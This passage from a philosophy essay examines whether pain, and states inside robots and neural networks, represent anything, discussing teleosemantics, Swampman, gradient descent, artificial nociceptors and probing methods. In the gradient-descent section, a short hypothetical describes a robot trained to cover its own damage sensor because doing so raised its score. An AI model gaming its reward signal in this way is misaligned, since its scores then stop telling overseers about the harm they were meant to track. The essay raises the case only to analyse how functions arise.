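Tye had considered this kind of case. Joggers seem to feel less pain in beautiful surroundings than on a track, and excited Scottish terriers seem to feel hardly any. Tye answered that the nervous system controls how much information gets through, which doesn't stop pain from being informative. Casser strengthens this answer before rejecting it. All the senses suppress some input. We don't usually taste our own saliva, hear the blood flowing in our ears or see the white blood cells that pass in front of our retinas. If you stare at a cross in the middle of a drawing, the rest of the drawing may fade from view. In each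 case the suppressed information is old or useless, and removing it helps us notice anything new.

Casser calls this kind of suppression a *filter* and contrasts it with a *gate*. A gate is at work when a soldier's leg is shattered and he feels nothing. The information is new and matters more than almost anything else about his body, but none of it gets through. Soldiers have gone on fighting on injured legs because they didn't know about the injuries. According to Casser, no other sense behaves like this; if vision had such gates, we would sometimes stop seeing.

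The contrast may be less sharp than he suggests. Sleeping people miss many new and important sounds, but nobody concludes that hearing isn't for informing them. Casser could answer that sleep shuts down much more than hearing, while the soldier is awake. Beecher's men are a more awkward case for him. They felt the needle but not the wound, which they already knew about by the time Beecher questioned them. That looks more like a filter on old information. But such a filter doesn't explain why the injury was painless at first, as it was for Carlen's soldiers and the Montreal patients. Casser's argument therefore depends more on the evidence about the first few minutes than on Beecher's.

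The earlier calculation for the damage detector helps explain why a gate might be useful. L was how much worse it is to miss damage than to respond to it. For a soldier under fire, L may be negative, because stopping to nurse an injured leg is more dangerous than running on it. It is then best not to respond, even if the damage is certain. A system that only had to inform would still signal the damage, but one that had to protect the animal would sometimes suppress the signal. So gating is good evidence that the overall job of the pain system is to protect the body. *The Pain System is Not a Bodily Disturbance Detector* reaches a similar conclusion from the effects of mood, thought and repeated stimulation on pain, and calls the pain system a "sophisticated security system".

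But informing could still be how pain protects the body when it does occur. A night watchman may switch off the alarm while he chases a burglar, but the alarm's job is still to alert him to burglars. Casser claims that informing isn't pain's *primary* contribution, and a defender of content might not need it to be primary.

The strength of the argument also depends on the theory of content. It is a serious problem for Tye, who can't easily say that conditions in battle are less than optimal when the brainstem is apparently doing what it evolved to do in an emergency. Casser includes Millikan among those who need pain to have the selected function of informing. But on the version of her theory described earlier, a signal's content is the condition under which the response to it succeeds. Guarding a leg succeeds when something threatens the leg, however often the brainstem stops the signal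 from being sent.

### Whether pain was ever selected to inform

Even if pain doesn't inform now, natural selection might originally have favoured it because it once did. Casser objects that nobody has produced evidence for this. Plausible stories about why a trait evolved are easy to make up and often turn out to be wrong, because traits can also arise by chance or as side effects of other traits. To support this story, we would need to show that animals that felt pain did better because it informed them about damage. We don't know when pain first appeared, or even whether to count the feeling or the whole nociceptive system as the trait that evolved.

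Casser also has some evidence against the story. Researchers have found both nociceptors and mechanisms that can inhibit their signals in mammals, birds, amphibians, fish, arthropods and many other animals. No study has shown that any group with nociceptors lacks such mechanisms, and some forms of modulation may be half a billion years old. If modulation rules out informing as pain's main job, and pain has always come with modulation, then informing was probably never its main job.

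Casser says this argument isn't conclusive, and I think it is weaker than his argument about the present. A mechanism that can reduce a signal may not be able to block it completely, and we can't tell from finding modulation in every living group whether it came before or after nociceptors. His demand for evidence is also very strict. Hardly anyone doubts that eyes evolved because seeing was useful, even though nobody observed it. The demand applies equally to Klein and Martínez, who think pain evolved to make animals protect themselves. Casser acknowledges that they too have to defend their assumptions about pain's function.

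### Useful pains and costly false alarms

Teleosemanticists can use the "better safe than sorry" argument to explain why so many pains are false. Coninx thinks the argument fits pain badly, for two reasons.

On this account, the benefit of true alarms outweighs the harm of false ones, so false alarms shouldn't be useful in themselves. But Coninx thinks that many pains without damage are useful. People can judge how hard they are exercising from the pain, and athletes who judge their exertion well gain more strength. This pain may also stop an animal from using up energy that it will need for a fight. A vague pain in the gut may lead someone to warm or massage the whole abdomen, which can relax a muscle in spasm wherever it is. And it makes sense for the same wound to hurt more in some situations than in others, because they call for different responses.

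This is a good objection to the claim that pain represents *damage*. It is weaker against theories like Millikan's, because the usefulness of these pains is a clue to what they represent. If the pain of exercise helps by stopping people before they exhaust themselves, perhaps it represents approaching exhaustion, and does so accurately.

Coninx's other reason is that pain is far more disruptive than a blink, the standard example of a better-safe-than-sorry response. A blink does almost no harm, while pain interrupts thought, limits movement and can ruin someone's life. She doubts that evolution would have produced a system that did this so often for nothing.

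We can check this with the detector described earlier, where missing some damage cost 100 and a false alarm cost 1. Suppose that a false alarm costs 20 instead. The threshold for firing rises from about 1% to:

C / (L + C) = 20 / (100 + 20) ≈ 17%

With the same cues as before, the costs over 10,000 moments are:

| The detector fires at | False alarms | Missed damage | Total cost if C = 1 | Total cost if C = 20 |
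|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cues only | 20 | 70 | 7,020 | 7,400 |
| Moderate and strong cues | 434 | 34 | 3,834 | 12,080 |
| Any cue | 1,904 | 4 | 2,304 | 38,480 |
| No cues | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The best detector now fires only at strong cues, and 40% of its firings are false alarms, compared with 95% before. Coninx is therefore right that alarms should be false less often when they are more harmful. But 40% is too high for false alarms to count as rare exceptions, and the rate depends on how the harm of missing damage compares with the harm of a false alarm. If the harm of missing damage were set at 2,000, the threshold would fall back to about 1%, and 95% of the best detector's firings would again be false alarms. The death of Miss C. suggests that missing damage is very harmful. Coninx accepts that people with pathological pains are more likely to survive than people who feel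 no pain, but she doubts that such a wasteful strategy would have evolved for so vital a system. I don't see how to tell whether she is right without some estimate of the actual harms.

The calculation also leaves out how long a false alarm lasts. A needless flinch takes a second, but a bad back can hurt for thirty years, and it is much harder to believe that decades of false pain are a side effect of a well-designed alarm. Coninx herself regards phantom pain and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, as disorders. Those who think pain has content can also call them disorders, since any theory has to allow that a system can break down.

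A defender could also reply that pain first evolved to indicate damage and only later acquired its other uses. Biologists call this *exaptation*, and the penguin's flipper is an example. Coninx objects that pain would need separate exaptations for exercise, anxiety and everything else on the list. The reply also requires an ancestor whose pain responded only to damage. Fish don't fit that description, because their natural opioids can alter their pain, if they feel any. That leaves insects and other invertebrates, and nobody knows whether they feel pain.

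### Itch and hunger

Pain might be an unusual case, so Coninx also considers other bodily sensations. Plants, insects, allergies, infections, drugs and nerve disorders can all make people itch, and so can watching someone else scratch. These causes share no single condition of the skin. Coninx thinks itching is useful because it leads to scratching, which can remove something poisonous or irritating.

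Tye suggested that hunger represents contractions of an empty stomach. But stomach fullness doesn't determine whether someone feels hungry, because blood sugar, hormones, stress and the smell of food also affect hunger. Hunger's job seems to be to maintain the body's energy supply. If hunger instead represents a shortage of energy, it is hard to explain why people feel it in the stomach and not all over.

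Strong representationalists think that a sensation's content wholly fixes how it feels, so sensations that feel different must have different contents. Coninx concludes that this view faces a dilemma. Contents narrow enough to tell the sensations apart, such as "tissue damage", "skin irritation" and "empty stomach", don't fit what causes the sensations, and contents broad enough to fit the causes no longer tell the sensations apart.

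Christopher Hill's proposal shows how the second problem arises. Hill thinks the intensity of a pain represents the degree of *harm*, meaning how far something impairs the body's proper functioning. This solves several problems about pain. The same wound may be more harmful in a dangerous place than in a safe one, so differences in how much it hurts needn't be errors. An inflamed appendix may impair a large part of the gut, so a pain spread over that area could be accurate. Even the pain of exercise might represent the harm of running out of energy. But irritating plants and starvation are harmful too. If harm is the content of pain, it also seems to be the content of itch and hunger, which don't feel like pain.

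A list of causes joined by "or" would fit the facts and distinguish the sensations, but it would bring back the disjunction problem and wouldn't explain why everything on the list feels much the same. Strong representationalists could also say that pain and itch present the same content in different *modes*, as sight and touch may both present a shape. Coninx thinks this would need evidence that the nervous system processes pain and itch differently, but the two share similar receptors and much the same brain network.

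I think there is some middle ground between the two sides of Coninx's dilemma. "A threat to tissue" and "a threat to the energy supply" are both fairly broad, but they would still distinguish pain from hunger. Itch is harder, because an irritant on the skin also threatens tissue. We could say that itch represents a threat that scratching would remove, and pain a threat that calls for rest or withdrawal. But then the appropriate action distinguishes the two contents, which is close to Klein and Martínez's view. Coninx thinks imperativism avoids her objections to strong representationalism, although she has argued elsewhere that it has trouble distinguishing sensations too.

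### A coarser content

Campos and De Luca-Noronha (2026), in *Disclaiming Anti-Representationalism About Pain*, give up the claim that content fixes how pain feels. They hold that pain represents only that some bodily condition has crossed a threshold of actual or potential threat. This is the *coarse-content view*, which they call "weak representationalism". On this view, a pain can misrepresent where the trouble is, how bad it is and what kind it is, and still correctly represent that there is some. For example, pain felt in the jaw during a heart attack misrepresents the location but correctly represents that the body is in danger. The location is wrong because nerves from different parts of the body converge on the same cells in the spinal cord or brainstem.

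Their main evidence concerns *primary headaches*, the kind with no known underlying illness, which include migraine. These used to look like clear cases of pain without any disturbance, because doctors found nothing wrong inside the head. Campos and De Luca-Noronha argue that doctors were often looking in the wrong place:

- Anatomists found nerves connecting the inside of the skull with the tissues outside it, first in mice and later in humans. Some headaches begin with inflammation in the bones, muscles or other tissues around the skull.
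- In a study of fifty patients during migraine attacks, about half had pain with a source outside the skull.
- Some chronic headaches come from the sutures, the joints between the bones of the skull, which may not fuse completely until a person's sixties or seventies. An old injury can leave the nerve endings there so irritable that a hard cough sets off the pain.
- Other migraines accompany changes in serotonin and in the width of blood vessels. These aren't damage, but Campos and De Luca-Noronha think they could lead to damage if they continued.

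They conclude that headaches with no disturbance are probably exceptions. The studies do show that failing to find a disturbance is a poor reason to conclude that there is none. But they mostly establish that *some* headaches have such causes, not how many. They also need a comparison with people who don't have headaches. If, to invent a figure, 60% of people have some irritation in a suture whether or not they have headaches, then a headache doesn't make irritation any more likely, and so doesn't even indicate it.

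### Whether the coarse-content view could be wrong

Chronic pain and phantom pain need a different explanation, because the part that hurts is often undamaged or, in phantom pain, missing. Campos and De Luca-Noronha say that the disturbance is in the nervous system itself. People with fibromyalgia, for example, don't release dopamine in response to painful stimuli as healthy people do. One theory of phantom pain is that the brain keeps sending commands to the missing limb and gets no feedback. The pain often eases when patients see a moving limb reflected in a mirror where the lost one would be, and in a randomised trial mirror therapy worked better than the control treatment. Campos and De Luca-Noronha conclude that these pains correctly indicate that something is wrong and misrepresent only where or what it is.

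The danger is that no pain could then be wholly false, because every pain has some cause in the nervous system. If nothing is wrong with the body part that hurts, we can always say that the system that produced the pain is faulty and that the pain correctly represents this fault. By the same reasoning, a smoke alarm set off by its own broken wiring would correctly represent the fault in its wiring.

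Campos and De Luca-Noronha see this danger and offer two replies. The first is that a neural event counts as a disturbance only if it impairs the pain system's ability to protect or regulate the body. The second is that the view is testable, because different kinds of disturbance should produce characteristic patterns of activity in the nervous system.

The prediction about patterns is too weak to help, because Aydede, who thinks pain has no descriptive content, would also expect different disturbances to produce different patterns of activity. The restriction to harmful faults is better, but Campos and De Luca-Noronha don't keep to it. When someone expects to be hurt, parts of the brainstem and cortex become more sensitive, and the person may feel pain before anything has happened. They say this pain represents the increased sensitivity, which they call a disturbance that "must be corrected",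 but they also say the pain puts the body in "an optimal state of readiness". If the system is working well, by their own rule there is no disturbance for the pain to represent, and the pain is either false or about something else, such as the expected injury.

It is also unclear why a chronic pain should be about the brain. Differences in brain chemistry might be effects of living with pain rather than its causes. A woman whose back hurts rests her back, which doesn't correct her dopamine levels. Campos and De Luca-Noronha suggest that the pain is a warning that her protective system is compromised, but they don't describe anything she or her nervous system does with the warning. On a theory like Millikan's, her pain is still about her back, and it is false if her back is healthy. That description seems more natural to me. Her pain is as real as any other, and calling it false doesn't imply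 that she is imagining it.

The coarse-content view can therefore be shown to be wrong, but only if its defenders say in advance what counts as a fault. The test for a fault can't rely on the patient's pain or on the lack of another explanation for the pain.

### Evidence that would decide

A fair test of the coarse-content view would begin with a list of faults that doctors could look for with scans or blood tests. Researchers would then examine people with unexplained chronic pain and a similar group without it, and the people reading the results wouldn't know who was in which group. The view predicts that the faults will be much more common among those in pain. Finding that the faults came before the pain would strengthen the view, and researchers could check this by following healthy people for several years. If many people in pain had none of the faults, the view's defenders would have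 to accept that many pains are false.

To find out whether the job of pain is to inform or to protect, we would need cases where the two jobs call for different amounts of pain. An experimenter could apply the same heat to volunteers' hands, with the same small risk of a burn, and vary only whether moving the hand would help. If pain mainly informs, it should depend on the heat and the risk, whereas if it mainly protects, it should be weaker when moving would be useless or harmful. The volunteers would have to believe that the risk was the same in both conditions, since anxiety alone can make heat hurt more.

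Testing Casser's distinction between filters and gates requires evidence about new injuries. Beecher's needle suggests an experiment with wounded animals that are escaping from a threat. If the spinal cord still passed on signals from a new injury, the system would be filtering out information the animal already had. If the spinal cord blocked those signals too, Casser would be right that the system is a gate. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically, but doctors could learn something by asking people who were hurt twice in one accident which injuries they felt and when.

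The question about evolution would be easier to answer if biologists found a group of animals with nociceptors and no way of modulating them. If the group had branched off early, that would suggest that simple damage detectors came first, as the exaptation reply requires. But it wouldn't show that those animals felt anything, so it would be only indirect evidence about pain.

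## Where the functions of built devices come from

On Dretske's account, the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because it has the function of indicating it. Stich notes that the strip has this function only because the thermostat's designer gave it that function. If the designer had instead used the strip as an ornament that curls up on cold evenings, it would bend in the same way but represent nothing.

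Philosophers call content *derived* if it comes from something else that already has content, as the strip's content comes from its designer's intentions, and *original* if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original content can't appeal to functions that designers assign, since that would explain content in terms of other content. We can still call the strip a representation, but we need to ask whether a built device could ever have original content, and whether an organism's content is any different from the device's.

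### A coin tester in Panama

Daniel Dennett argued in the 1980s that a built device's physical makeup alone doesn't determine its function. His example is the device that tests coins in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain state and accepts the coin. Sometimes it goes into the same state for a worthless metal slug, and its owners call this a mistake.

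Now suppose that someone ships the device to Panama. For some years American mints made Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The device accepts quarter-balboas by going into exactly the same state as before, but its new owners count different coins as mistakes:

| Coin accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
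| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett agreed with Millikan that what the device's state means depends on why the device is there, even though nothing inside it has changed. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may soon acquire a meaning if someone notices that the device is useful.

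Jerry Fodor thought the example had no bearing on minds, because a coin tester has only derived content. Dennett replied with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and can do so only by lying unconscious in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. Since you can't steer it while you are asleep, you have to build it to make plans, learn from errors and bargain with other robots. If artefacts can have only derived content, even this robot's plans are about things only because you built it to protect you. Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" for their genes, so Dennett concluded that if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

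Dennett also thought that when the evidence about a state's function supports two answers about its meaning equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right. Most people would accept this about the coin tester, but he thought it was just as true of frogs and people.

### Whether organisms are different

The comparison with genes doesn't show that the content of our internal states is derived. A designer's intentions have content, which the thermostat's strip can inherit, but natural selection has no intentions, as Dennett himself stressed. The content of a frog's internal states may depend on its ancestors' history, but it is original by the usual definition because it doesn't come from anything else that has content.

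Dennett's claim about deeper facts is harder to answer, because the frog's history seems to leave open whether its state means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". But derived content can be more definite than original content. The makers of a coin tester can say that they want it to detect quarters, not just discs of a certain size and weight. The frog evolved by natural selection, so nobody can say what its state was intended to detect.

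Dretske thought that a machine could get original content only by learning. In correspondence with Dennett, he allowed that engineers could build a machine that *acquired* such content, but not one that had it from the start. On its first day, the robot with the capsule would have only the functions its builders assigned, however well they had foreseen its surroundings. As it learned, its states could gain functions that nobody had assigned.

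Fodor objected that Dretske's view requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its content and the later period when it can be wrong, and that learning has no such line. This objection doesn't seem fatal. Children also learn words gradually, and although there is no exact moment when a child who calls a fox a cat starts to be mistaken, she is certainly mistaken if she still does it at ten.

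### A copy with no history

Any theory that bases content on history has to deny content to things without a history, such as the burnt woman's chance duplicate. Davidson's original story, from 1987, is about *Swampman*, a copy of Davidson that forms by accident in a swamp. Davidson's friends notice no difference. But the copy has no past, so on standard teleosemantic theories nothing in its head has a function. It therefore has no beliefs about philosophy, doesn't see the people it greets, and can't mistake one of them for another.

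Defenders of these theories have several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Neander argues that our intuitions about Swampman come from a habit that is reliable in real life. In nature, anything so intricately organised has come about through selection, so we assume that its parts have functions.
- Millikan and Neander compare content to water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such a thing was never possible. In the same way, we can imagine that Swampman has thoughts although he couldn't have any.
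- Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts. He says that teleosemantics is about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

Papineau's reply is less helpful for built devices, since they are part of the actual world and most of them have no evolutionary history.

Other philosophers define function without relying on past selection. For Nanay, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Swampman's heart would then have a function as soon as it existed. One objection is that almost anything would contribute to fitness in some circumstances. Piccinini instead identifies functions with regular contributions to biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. Neither definition applies easily to a thermostat or a neural network, which has no fitness or biological goals.

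Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Swampman to ask whether content requires the right historical origin or can also come from learning and design. They raise the question about large language models, which didn't evolve either. But unlike Swampman, who has no history, a language model has a long history of training, so the issue is whether training is the right sort of history.

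### Shea's robot

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a theory on which it could be. He bases content on what he calls *task functions*. An output is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the output robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances.
- Natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised the output, or the output has helped to keep an organism alive, or someone designed the system to produce it.

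Shea counts design as a source of functions because designed systems behave much like systems whose functions come from other sources. But he doesn't use design to explain original content, since designers' intentions already have content.

The requirement of robustness excludes the firing pin, which responds to one thing and does one thing. Shea contrasts it with a simple robot that moves back and forth along a line. One register inside it, r, varies with the robot's position. Another, t, holds a fixed number. The robot calculates the difference:

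δ = t − r

It then moves forwards if δ is positive, backwards if δ is negative, and stops if δ is zero. Suppose r equals the robot's position in metres and t is 10. At 4 metres δ is 6, so the robot moves forwards, and at 13 metres δ is −3, so it moves back. Wherever it starts, it ends up at 10 metres.

Suppose there is a charging point at 10 metres, and that t used to change at random until the robot happened to stop there and the recharging fixed t at 10. Through learning, the robot has now acquired the function of getting to the charging point. If a fault later makes r read 3 metres too high, the robot will stop at 7 metres, where r is 10, and its battery will run down. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented the robot's position.

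Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together an identical robot by chance. If a jolt changes its t from 10 to 7 right after it forms, we have no reason to call this a fault, because stopping at 7 metres is no worse than stopping at 10. Once the robot has recharged at 10 metres and learned from it, we do have a reason to call such a change a fault. Shea therefore accepts that Swampman has no content when he first appears, but thinks he would soon acquire some. On theories that require an evolutionary history, Swampman would have none even after a long life of learning.

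(Shea also tells a version in which the robot doesn't learn, and recharging matters only because it keeps the robot running. But his definition counts survival only for organisms, so strictly speaking a robot needs to learn.)

### What gradient descent selects

Engineers usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*. A network turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a score, the *loss*, that measures how far the output is from the one the engineers want. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single weight w:

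new w = w − η × (rate of change of the loss with w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is w times its input. If the input is 2, the desired output is 1, and w is 0.2, then the output is 0.4 and the squared-error loss is 0.36. The rate of change of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4. With η at 0.1, the new weight is 0.44, which brings the output to 0.88 and the loss down to about 0.014.

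*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. But training differs from natural selection, which keeps the variants that do better among those that already exist. In the example, no network with a weight of 0.44 ever competed with the one whose weight was 0.2. The program raised the weight because of a calculation about what a higher weight would do.

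This matters if functions require selection among rivals. Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some things persist longer than others, even without copying themselves, but gradient descent doesn't clearly meet even that condition. Shea's account fits gradient descent better. He requires only that feedback on past outputs helped produce the present disposition, and he counts feedback on near misses. An output of 0.4 that training corrects to 0.88 seems to be a near miss.

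It is less clear which effect the training selects for. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise burns in photographs labelled by doctors, and every photograph of a burn happens to include a ruler. A state that responds to rulers would reduce the loss just as much as one that responds to burns. We could say that the state's function is to indicate burns, rulers or doctors' labels. This is the frog's problem again, but with a further difficulty. When a frog caught something nutritious, the food itself kept the frog alive. During training, the network's output has no effect on the burns, and the only result that affects the weights is whether the output matches the label.

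When animals learn from rewards, their behavior can acquire functions other than getting the reward. Shea describes people who learn to touch a target on a screen to win points. Touching the target becomes a function of their reaching, even though the points reinforced it. The points only explain how they learned to do this. Similarly, the fact that a network is trained on a score doesn't show that its functions can only concern that score.

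Whether training gives a network functions that concern the world seems to depend on how its score is produced. If a robot scores better only when its hand avoids damage, it can acquire the function of avoiding damage. Suppose instead that the score comes from a damage sensor that the robot can cover. If covering the sensor raised the score during training, then training would have given the robot the function of covering it. Shea discusses a similar case, in which a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres in its brain. Pressing the lever is a genuine function of the rat, although it does the rat no good.

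In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Its success depends on what people wrote, and on the world only to the extent that their writing depends on it. But some texts are much easier to predict by keeping track of what they describe. In a record of a chess game, the likely next move depends on where the pieces are, so training could favour an internal state because it tracks their positions. There would then be good reason to say that the state's function is to indicate where the pieces are. Researchers can use probes and interventions to find out whether a particular network has such a state.

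The engineers' choice of score doesn't by itself make a network's content derived. A dog trainer decides when to give the dog a biscuit, and the experimenter decided when Dretske's rat would get food. Few people would conclude that the animals' internal states are about only what the trainer or experimenter intends. Those states acquired their functions from what happened during training, even though someone else arranged it. A network seems no different, unless gradient descent fails to count as learning for some other reason.

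### Whether these theories assume what they explain

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that none of these theories explains how a system first comes to represent anything. According to teleosemantics, selection gives content to a state that guides behaviour in the right way. Wu argues that this assumes a system that already uses its states as guides, without explaining how such a system could arise. Wu finds the same gap in Dretske's account of learning, because a state can acquire the function of responding to something only in a system whose parts are already suitably connected. Shea's theory also requires an internal organisation of the right kind. Wu accepts that teleosemantics may still explain why a state has one content and not another.

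The charge of circularity holds only if the connections that learning or selection starts with are already representational, and they don't seem to be. In Dretske's rat, the state that responded to the light had nothing to do with pressing the lever until training connected them. A neural network is an even clearer example, because its weights are usually random before training. Its later layers already respond to the states of earlier ones, but not in a useful way. Training makes these responses useful, and no step requires the network to have already been using its states as representations.

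But Wu's notion of representation is demanding. The system must use the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and a wrong state must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. The magnetic bacterium that swims to its death doesn't meet these requirements, because nothing in it detects that anything has gone wrong. A network doesn't clearly meet them either. The loss measures its errors during training, but the training program calculates the loss, and after training the network may produce a wrong answer without anything in it changing. Teleosemantics can explain how a state comes to have a standard it can fail to meet, but Wu is right that it takes more to explain how a system could hold itself to that standard.

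### Robots with artificial nociceptors

Engineers have begun to build devices that they call artificial nociceptors. *Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices*, a review from 2026, lists four features of real nociceptors that such a device should copy:

- It sends a signal only when a stimulus passes a threshold.
- It doesn't get used to a harmful stimulus that continues.
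- It returns to normal after the stimulus stops.
- It becomes more sensitive after an injury.

A device could have all four without anyone having settled whether its signal is about anything.

*High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robotic arm with what its makers call a "pain perception system". A heat sensor produces a voltage that depends on a difference in temperature, and a circuit amplifies it. When the voltage passes a threshold, and only then, a motor moves the arm in a way the makers fixed in advance.

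If this signal has any content, it comes from the makers. We can show this by giving the arm a new use, as Dennett did with the coin tester. Suppose a café buys the arm and sets it up beside a griddle, so that it drops in the batter when the griddle is hot enough. The voltage that used to mean "too hot" now means "ready", because the signal has only the job its owners give it. A café could also use a cook's pain to find out whether the griddle was hot, by asking her to touch it, but her pain would still make her pull her hand away and look after it.

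The arm is also a poor example of a command. Its voltage can produce only one fixed movement, which makes it a trigger rather than a command on Ward's test. The same may be true of the electronic skin announced in City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025). The university says the skin has "active pain detection", which sets off reflex-like protective responses to intense or persistent pressure without central processing. A New Atlas report more cautiously describes the signal as functional, involving no emotional pain or higher-level experience.

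A more interesting case is the artificial skin that Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, trained by gradient descent. A grid of copper wires under a sheet of silicone rubber measures touch at 36 points. Fukagawa and Matsumoto recorded 300 sequences of ordinary touches by one hand on undamaged skin, and trained a network to reconstruct each pattern of touch and to predict the next one. The system then works as follows:

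1. It calculates a "pain score", which combines the network's errors in reconstructing and predicting the current touch.
2. If the score is higher than about 95% of the scores for normal touch, twice in a row, the system raises a pain flag.
3. Raising the flag quickly lowers the threshold for the next one, and the threshold then recovers slowly. This imitates the way injured skin becomes tender.
4. A separate "damage score" measures how far the network's internal state has departed from normal, with less weight on brief changes. The system can report new damage only if the pain flag is up.

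Fukagawa and Matsumoto call these scores internal representations and describe pain as a warning of possible damage. In one test they touched both intact skin and skin with a 3 cm cut. The system reported damage in 117 of 337 readings from the cut skin (35%) and in none of 346 readings from the intact skin. They state in their abstract that strong touch also produced no false positives. But when they pressed hard on intact skin once a second, the system reported damage in 72 of 340 readings (21%).

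The pain score is the same quantity as the loss that the network was trained to reduce, so training favoured weights that kept the score low for ordinary touch. It never favoured a high score in response to harm, because the training data contained no harm. The network may have acquired the function of reconstructing and predicting touch, but its errors didn't acquire the function of indicating danger. That function came from Fukagawa and Matsumoto, who decided to treat large errors as pain. So although a learning process produced the network, its "pain" gets its content from the designers, as the strip in a thermostat does.

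The score tracks unfamiliarity. It can be high when someone presses hard on healthy skin, so it doesn't meet Tye's definition of representing damage. Even the coarse-content view, which requires only some threat to the body, would fit it badly. A gentle touch from a gloved hand might also raise the score because the network wasn't trained on any. If we take the score to mean "this input is unlike the training data", it will nearly always be accurate, but it won't be about harm.

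The rule that there is no new damage without pain is also unlike anything in people. Beecher's wounded soldiers knew they were wounded whether or not it hurt. Fukagawa and Matsumoto nevertheless compare the rule to human skin, which they say doesn't treat a painless state as damage. In the test with the cut skin, the damage score passed its threshold before the pain flag turned on, so for a while the rule prevented the system from reporting damage that the score already indicated.

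An imperativist would find even less support here than in the heat-sensing arm, because in these tests the pain flag changed a threshold and allowed another flag to go up but didn't move anything. Fukagawa and Matsumoto hope that robots will eventually use the system to protect themselves. If a robot with this skin learned to pull away, change its grip or put down what it was carrying because doing so had kept its skin intact, its pain flag could acquire a function that nobody had assigned. On Shea's theory, that function could give the flag content of its own. This would be a reason to think that the robot was in pain only to someone who already believed, as Tye does, that having a feeling is just having the right kind of content.

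## What would show that a neural network's internal state has content

Fukagawa and Matsumoto gave their pain score its function, but most of the activity inside a trained network has no assigned function. Engineers can print every number in that activity without knowing how any of them relates to the world. Researchers therefore look for signals by first training a probe to read a piece of information from the activity, then changing the activity and observing the effect on the output.

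### Reading a signal and changing it

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activity*. Researchers run the network on labelled inputs, such as sentences marked "past" or "present", and record the activity at one layer. They then train a probe, a much smaller program, to predict the labels from that activity. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "past" if the total is above a threshold. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, if the probe scores well on new inputs, researchers conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the labelled property, such as tense.

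*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses the example of Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe can read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. If representing something is just carrying information about it, this is enough to show that Othello-GPT represents the board, and nothing about language models in particular prevents them from representing the world.

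But the probe isn't part of the network. Like the forester with the tree rings, it can read something that the system itself never uses. To find out about use, researchers can remove the information from the activity, or they can *steer* the network by adding a fixed pattern:

new activity = old activity + c × v

Here v is a list of numbers, called a *vector* or *direction*, and c sets its strength. If the output changes as expected, and random patterns that disturb the network equally don't have the same effect, the network uses something about that activity.

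An intervention doesn't show what the activity is about. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) took one language model's activity as it processed a question, used a second program to translate it into a form another model could take, and inserted it there. With one pair of models, the receiving model's text moved towards the question in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the activity came from the wrong question. With two other pairs it never did. Even for the successful pair, Cárdenas Piepereit claims only to have moved the *vehicle*, the physical carrier of content, and not any meaning. Likewise, a state that changes the output within a single network might be only a trigger in Ward's sense.

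### Harding's criteria

The most worked-out proposal for combining the two methods comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform some task.
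- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property.

In her toy example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. We can't assess this explanation without knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb.

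A probe tests the first criterion. The probe gives a probability for each label, and its *loss* measures how far these probabilities are from the truth. If we measure both loss and uncertainty in bits, then:

information in the activity ≥ uncertainty about the label − average loss of the probe

The sign is "≥" because a better probe might find more.

Harding tests the second criterion by reducing the information, leaving the activity otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the system does worse at its task. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. The intervention therefore has to make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers less certain, and Harding regards the choice of stand-ins as an open problem. The same activity also carries information about many properties, so removing information about one may damage information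 about others.

To test for misrepresentation, she proposes a second intervention that corrects the activity. If BERT accepted the sentence after researchers changed its activity from "verb" to "noun", that would be good evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

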